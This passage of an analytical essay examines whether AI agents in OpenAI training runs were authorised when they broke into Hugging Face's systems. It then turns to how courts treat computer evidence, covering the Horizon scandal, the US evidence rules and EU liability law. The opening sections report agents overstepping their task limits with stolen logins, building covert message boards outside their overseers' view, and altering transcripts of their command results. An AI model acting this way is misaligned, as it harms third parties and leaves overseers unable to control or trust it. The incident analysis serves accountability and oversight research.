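The first of the five tests is enough to show that the break-in was illegitimate. Only Hugging Face could permit access to its production systems, and it had not done so. A stolen password did not give that permission, even if it worked. OpenAI could not have authorized the access either, even by ordering the attack in writing or approving it afterwards.

The rule that applied to the agents was their task instructions, which allowed an attack only on an assigned program, through one specified flaw. The break-in therefore did not match the assignment. One agent noted this in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." No rule allowed the break-in under any conditions, so there were no required facts to check.

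The agents had something that looked like an approval process. They assigned work, announced plans and gave one another a chance to object. One agent asked the others on the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto may have prevented some harm, but an approval would have been worthless because no agent on the board had any authority over Hugging Face's systems.

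Wijk and colleagues report that agents asked for access to restricted datasets and, in a few cases, got approval. OpenAI describes agents using other people's accounts, and at least one agent chose a stolen login for such a request because the account looked well established. An approval obtained this way is genuine, but the dataset's owner gave it to the account holder, so it fails the match test, just as an approval for one ticket does when an agent uses it to change another.

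### What had OpenAI permitted?

The agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems are harder to judge, because OpenAI could have permitted them. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls the message boards "unauthorized channels". But according to its technical report, the agents built the first board in May with a shared login that OpenAI had given them for fetching software packages, and they did not have to exploit any flaw. In early July, OpenAI withdrew that login from new runs. Agents could still create folders with the minimal access they needed to install packages, so they built another board.

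The notes were authorised if the login permitted any use of the package service that the software allowed, but not if it permitted only fetching packages. The second reading is more convincing, because OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and had a separate tool for runs in which it wanted them to cooperate. But neither report reproduces the full instructions. On the published evidence, the notes probably fail the match test, though this is less certain than for the break-in.

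OpenAI allowed some training runs to reach the internet through a controlled service and blocked others. In one of the runs with access, on 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file, using a login that one of the site's users had exposed. The agent was allowed to visit the site but not to use someone else's login. To judge whether an agent's visit to Hugging Face was legitimate, a reviewer would need to know the settings for that run.

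OpenAI's staff also knew about some of this activity before July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. Declining to stop an activity is not the same as authorising it, though someone defending the agents might argue that this advice amounted to permission. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and nobody with the power to approve the activity appears to have known enough to ratify it. Even if the advice did count as permission, it could have covered only OpenAI's own systems.

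The alert matters more for responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight may explain part of the criticism, but the criticism rests largely on what people at OpenAI knew at the time. Staff had identified the message board and the route into the network on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also took the package service offline on 5 July after finding that someone had gained administrator control of it, and resumed the tests two days later.

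OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves more caution because OpenAI made it already knowing what the system had to find, and the outside researchers' remit did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

### An investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the first message boards in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's response to the incident, and the question of whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they mark it, OpenAI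 removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that they had future access in mind while drafting, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

These terms did not stop them from contradicting OpenAI about the motive or reporting the altered transcripts. OpenAI also gave them more data when their test exposed a gap, but they could check OpenAI's data only against other data from OpenAI. Evidence from outside the company, such as Hugging Face's records, supports the account of the break-in but cannot confirm what the agents wrote in their reasoning or what instructions they had received.

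Early public statements also needed correcting. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, notes that one edit replaced strong wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. OpenAI later clarified that incidents involving the UK government's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular were separate from this one. Dubach considers such changes acceptable as long as each correction is dated, so that readers can tell what the organisations knew and when.

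Some questions remain open even for the period the researchers studied. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they do not know what. They also do not know whether the agents would eventually have fooled the scorer.

According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. In this investigation, the researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack, and the effects of training were outside their remit. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and told the researchers that its own staff could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the break-in, but it prevented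 anyone from testing whether the same agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if given a solvable task or a clearer instruction.

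## What proof do courts and regulators require of machine records?

An auditor who cannot tell whether the 10:05 refund was authorised can call it undecidable. But if the retailer sues the customer to get its 4,000 euros back, the judge must order repayment or refuse it, even if the approval log is gone. Courts therefore have rules about which records they may consider, how sure they have to be, and who loses if they remain unsure.

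| Term | Question for the court | Applied to the retailer's approval log |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | May the court consider the log at all? | The log has to meet the legal conditions for this kind of evidence |
| Authenticity | Is the log what the retailer claims it is? | It is the approval service's log for that morning, not another file or an edited copy |
| Reliability | Does the process behind the log produce correct entries? | The service records withdrawals correctly and at the right time |
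| Weight | How much does the log count against other evidence? | The manager may testify that she withdrew her approval at 10:06, after the payment |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if a fact remains unproven? | The retailer, if it is suing for the money |
| Standard of proof | How convinced must the court be? | In a civil case, that the fact is more likely than not; for a criminal conviction, beyond reasonable doubt |

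A log can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If the approval service's clock is wrong, its log is authentic but unreliable, and a matching hash supports only its authenticity.

### How Horizon's records convicted sub-postmasters

British courts assumed that software was reliable in the Post Office Horizon cases and convicted hundreds of innocent people. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software maintained by Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It could also prosecute without involving the police or the public prosecutor.

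Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement in a document produced by a computer inadmissible without proof that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The section also required proof that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

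The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Society Gazette. The Post Office had argued for repeal in its response to the commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The article also reports that the barrister Paul Marshall thinks the commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them.

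Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working properly, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was. This seemingly light burden was hard for sub-postmasters to meet because the evidence was usually inside a system they could not inspect.

One fault came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. A sub-postmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. When she pressed Enter, the screen did not close, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. According to Horizon, the branch now had £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short. A hash chain would not have detected the error, because the software had written all four entries itself.

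Two cases show how hard it was to challenge the figures. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and in 2007 the High Court held that he had to prove his signed accounts were wrong. He lost, and the costs order of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Seema Misra stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon, and her lawyers tried unsuccessfully to stop the trial because the Post Office had not disclosed enough. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

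Solicitors Journal reports evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew of bugs sub-postmasters could not have seen, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The complaint in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* is that the burden fell on the party without access to the system, while the other party had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

How much the legal presumption itself contributed is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may have worked mainly as a background assumption that made prosecutors and judges less inclined to ask for proof.

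That assumption can mislead a court even when the software is nearly always right. Suppose 10,000 branches file monthly accounts, or 120,000 a year, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one of every 2,000 accounts. Then 99.95% of the accounts are free of this error, but 60 a year show a false shortfall. If theft causes another 60 large shortfalls, half of all large shortfalls are false. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, so the high success rate across all accounts is weak evidence about the cases that reach court.

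### What judges found in 2019 and 2021

More than 500 sub-postmasters, including Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust. He found that its successor was only slightly better, and that bugs had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times.

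He also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the first version, an entry that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it, so the user name in such a log is weak evidence of who acted.

The Bates case was civil and overturned no convictions. In *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people who appealed. Their prosecutions had depended on Horizon's figures, with no independent evidence that money was missing. The court upheld the other three convictions because it did not consider Horizon's reliability essential to those prosecutions.

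It was enough for the judges that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults and disclose them properly. They did not have to find that a bug had affected each of the 39 branches, which by then would often have been impossible. The court also found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and proceeded as if the accused had to prove there was none. This reversed the burden of proof, because the prosecution has to prove theft, including that a loss occurred.

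Counts of the Horizon convictions differ. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, while Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that legislation overturned around 900. The lower figure usually covers the Post Office's own prosecutions, and the higher one also includes cases from other bodies such as the Crown Prosecution Service. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 because individual appeals would have taken too long.

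### What the government's call for evidence led to

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable for criminal cases. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs. It wanted to leave out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones. The breathalyser is a doubtful example, because it calculates its result from a sensor's signal.

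The Ministry of Justice promised in its call for evidence, which closed on 15 April 2025, to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in February 2026 to bring back section 69. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported admissibility requirements of this kind in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and cited the growing use of AI as a further reason. According to Parallel Parliament, a more flexible amendment in March would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

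During the March debate, one peer asked the minister to pursue the matter through the procedural rules for civil cases as well as criminal ones. Parallel Parliament reports that the peer also complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable remained. Civil cases matter here because the call for evidence covered only criminal trials, while Castleton lost his money in a civil one.

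### How American courts admit a log

American federal courts distinguish between what a person recorded and what a machine recorded. A person's out-of-court statement is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that it is true. Hearsay is normally inadmissible because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. The manager's typed approval would usually need an exception to this rule, such as the one for business records.

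In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant claimed that he was still in Mexico when border agents arrested him. An agent had read coordinates from a GPS device, and Google Earth had placed a labelled marker at those coordinates, north of the border. The appeal court held that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay, but that one the program placed automatically was not, because no person had made the statement. The prosecution may still have to authenticate such evidence by proving that the program works.

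In the refund case, four of the Federal Rules of Evidence would be relevant.

| Evidence | Rule | What the party offering it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's typed approval | 803(6), business records | Someone with knowledge made or supplied it at about that time, the business kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice |
| The payment gateway's automatic entry | 901(b)(9), processes and systems | A description of the system, and evidence that it produces an accurate result |
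| The same entry, without a witness in court | 902(13), certified electronic records | A written certificate from a qualified person, with notice to the other side |
| The auditor's copy of the gateway's data | 902(14), certified copies | A certificate that the copy is identical to the original, normally because the hashes match |

Once a party has met the conditions for a business record, its opponent has to show that the record is untrustworthy. This rule resembles the English presumption and has the same weakness if only the party offering the record knows about the system's faults.

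Certificates under 902(13) and 902(14) establish authenticity, so a party need not bring in a technician to confirm undisputed facts. An opponent can still argue that the data were wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, notes that the threshold for authenticity is much lower than the one for reliability. To authenticate an item, a party only has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, but to admit an expert's opinion, the judge must be persuaded that it is more likely than not reliable.

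Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by requiring an "accurate result" as part of authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a memorandum for the committee made this criticism but warned that abolishing the rule could make other evidence, including simple machine output, harder to authenticate.

### The attempt to write a rule for AI

Under Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. A non-expert witness may avoid this requirement. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents this, and he looks to the hearsay rule for a solution. The advisory committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because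 its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The committee instead proposed a new Rule 707. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes an early wording that exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments".

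After six months of public comment, the committee rewrote the proposal. Under the May 2026 draft, a party would have to show four things:

- The output will help the judge or jury.
- The output rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The principles and methods behind it are reliable.
- The system applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. According to the committee's note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that wanted to use an AI system's conclusions in court would therefore have a reason to keep good logs even if no law required them.

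The draft now covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This narrower scope probably excludes Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software. It also excludes a log entry that a payment went out at 10:05, because a human witness would not need expertise to report that. The draft would probably cover a model's score for how likely a customer is to commit fraud.

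Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee decided in June 2026 not to recommend action and returned the proposal for further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at an October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

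The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence. An opponent would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated at least part of the item. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition covers synthetic text, so it might apply to transcripts in which agents replaced the real results of commands, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts, so the need for such a rule is uncertain.

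### When the company has to open its files

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses the problem that Castleton and Misra faced, but in a different kind of case. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm that defects cause. Suppose an insulin pump's software gives a patient too much insulin, and only the manufacturer can read the pump's log. The patient still has to prove that the pump was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps him in several ways.

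1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as hospital measurements and the amount of insulin left in the pump.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
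4. If the manufacturer does disclose it but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because the software is so complex, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

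The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must incorporate it into national law by the same date, and they may make their rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it. If a state is late, a patient cannot rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule.

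The new rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help the retailer recover 4,000 euros or help someone wrongly refused a benefit get compensation.

### Rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

People who want to challenge a refused loan or contract can instead use data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month because the customer failed an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide what the customer could demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

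The court held that the credit agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency could, for example, tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A reviewer can check such an answer by changing one input at a time, as with Steve's refused loan. Because the explanation must cover what the agency actually did, a simplified model that produces the same refusal for other reasons would not meet this standard.

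If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides by weighing the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people affected by a decision to have the organisation that used an AI system clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those for credit, hiring and public benefits. It applies if the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the system's help. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It may have little practical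 effect before December 2027, when the Act's duties for high-risk systems start.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles generally allow significant decisions without human involvement, which the old rule allowed only in a few situations, but set tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

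The British safeguards apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that wants to avoid them needs evidence that an employee really considered the case, such as a record of the recommendations the employee rejected, rather than just a ticked box.

These rights help a person find out what happened and get someone to review the decision, but they don't make a court presume that the decision was wrong. Someone refused a loan, for example, still needs a legal ground to overturn the refusal.

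### Who loses when the record is missing?

| Legal regime | Who is likely to lose | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal law | The prosecution, if it cannot prove guilt without the record | In the Horizon cases, the missing evidence of faults hurt the defendants |
| US federal civil cases | Whoever has the burden of proof | A court can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable if a party destroyed it to deprive the other side of it |
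| EU product liability | The manufacturer, if it fails to disclose evidence it has | The position is less clear if the log never existed |
| EU and UK data protection | The organisation, which has to demonstrate to the regulator that it complied | The decision itself may stand |

The American rule on lost evidence, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, distinguishes carelessness from intent. If the retailer carelessly lost an approval log that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the court could order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The court would have to find that the retailer meant to deprive its opponent of the log before it could tell the jury to assume the log was unfavourable. Because intent is hard to prove, the rule can also protect a company that destroyed its log on purpose.

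The Product Liability Directive does not require proof of intent. Its disclosure duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer could argue that it cannot disclose a log it never kept. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap. One of its examples of a breach that can lead to a presumption of defect is a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a manufacturer that ignores them may therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

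### Would strict rules make ordinary computer evidence unusable?

The main argument against strict rules is that computers now produce or store a large part of all evidence. The Ministry of Justice warned that section 69, if Parliament reinstated it today, could cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports the ministry's concern that reform could slow prosecutions. In the United States, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence", and most commenters on Rule 707 found that term too broad.

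The objection to the wording is sound, but experience with section 69 does not support the larger claim. Courts applied the section for about 14 years and still convicted shoplifters and drunk drivers. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a store detective had searched the till records and found no sale of the goods in the defendant's bag. The House of Lords accepted her evidence that the tills worked, because she knew how they operated, and held that the prosecution would rarely need a computer expert. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), a breathalyser's clock was wrong, but the Lords admitted the reading because the fault did not affect the measurement of alcohol. A wrong clock in the retailer's approval service could determine whether the refund was authorised, so a court has to ask whether the fault affects the disputed fact.

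Section 69 may have been too easy to satisfy. In the Bates case, a Fujitsu employee's witness statement included a standard assurance, close to the section's old wording, that the system had been operating properly. The Post Office could probably have given the same assurance in every prosecution. An admissibility rule also doesn't help a defendant who pleads guilty. Jo Hamilton, after whom the 2021 appeal is named, had admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge.

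Computer Weekly reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission has referred two convictions to the Court of Appeal. Both were based on Capture, an older accounting program that Post Office branches used in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. The Post Office is contesting both appeals. If the court quashes the convictions, section 69 will have failed to prevent them.

The March 2026 amendment is less burdensome because it requires proof of reliability only for evidence that someone can reasonably challenge. Most text messages and till receipts would be admitted without argument. But a defendant may need information from inside the system before she can make a reasonable challenge, and Misra's expert could not get it. The court would therefore have to order the system's owner to disclose the system's known faults first. Fujitsu already kept a list of known errors in Horizon, so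 handing it over would have taken little work. Legal Cheek reports that the ministry warned that new evidence rules would not address deliberate failures to disclose. Courts need penalties for those failures that are severe enough to leave an owner worse off for hiding the list than for producing it.
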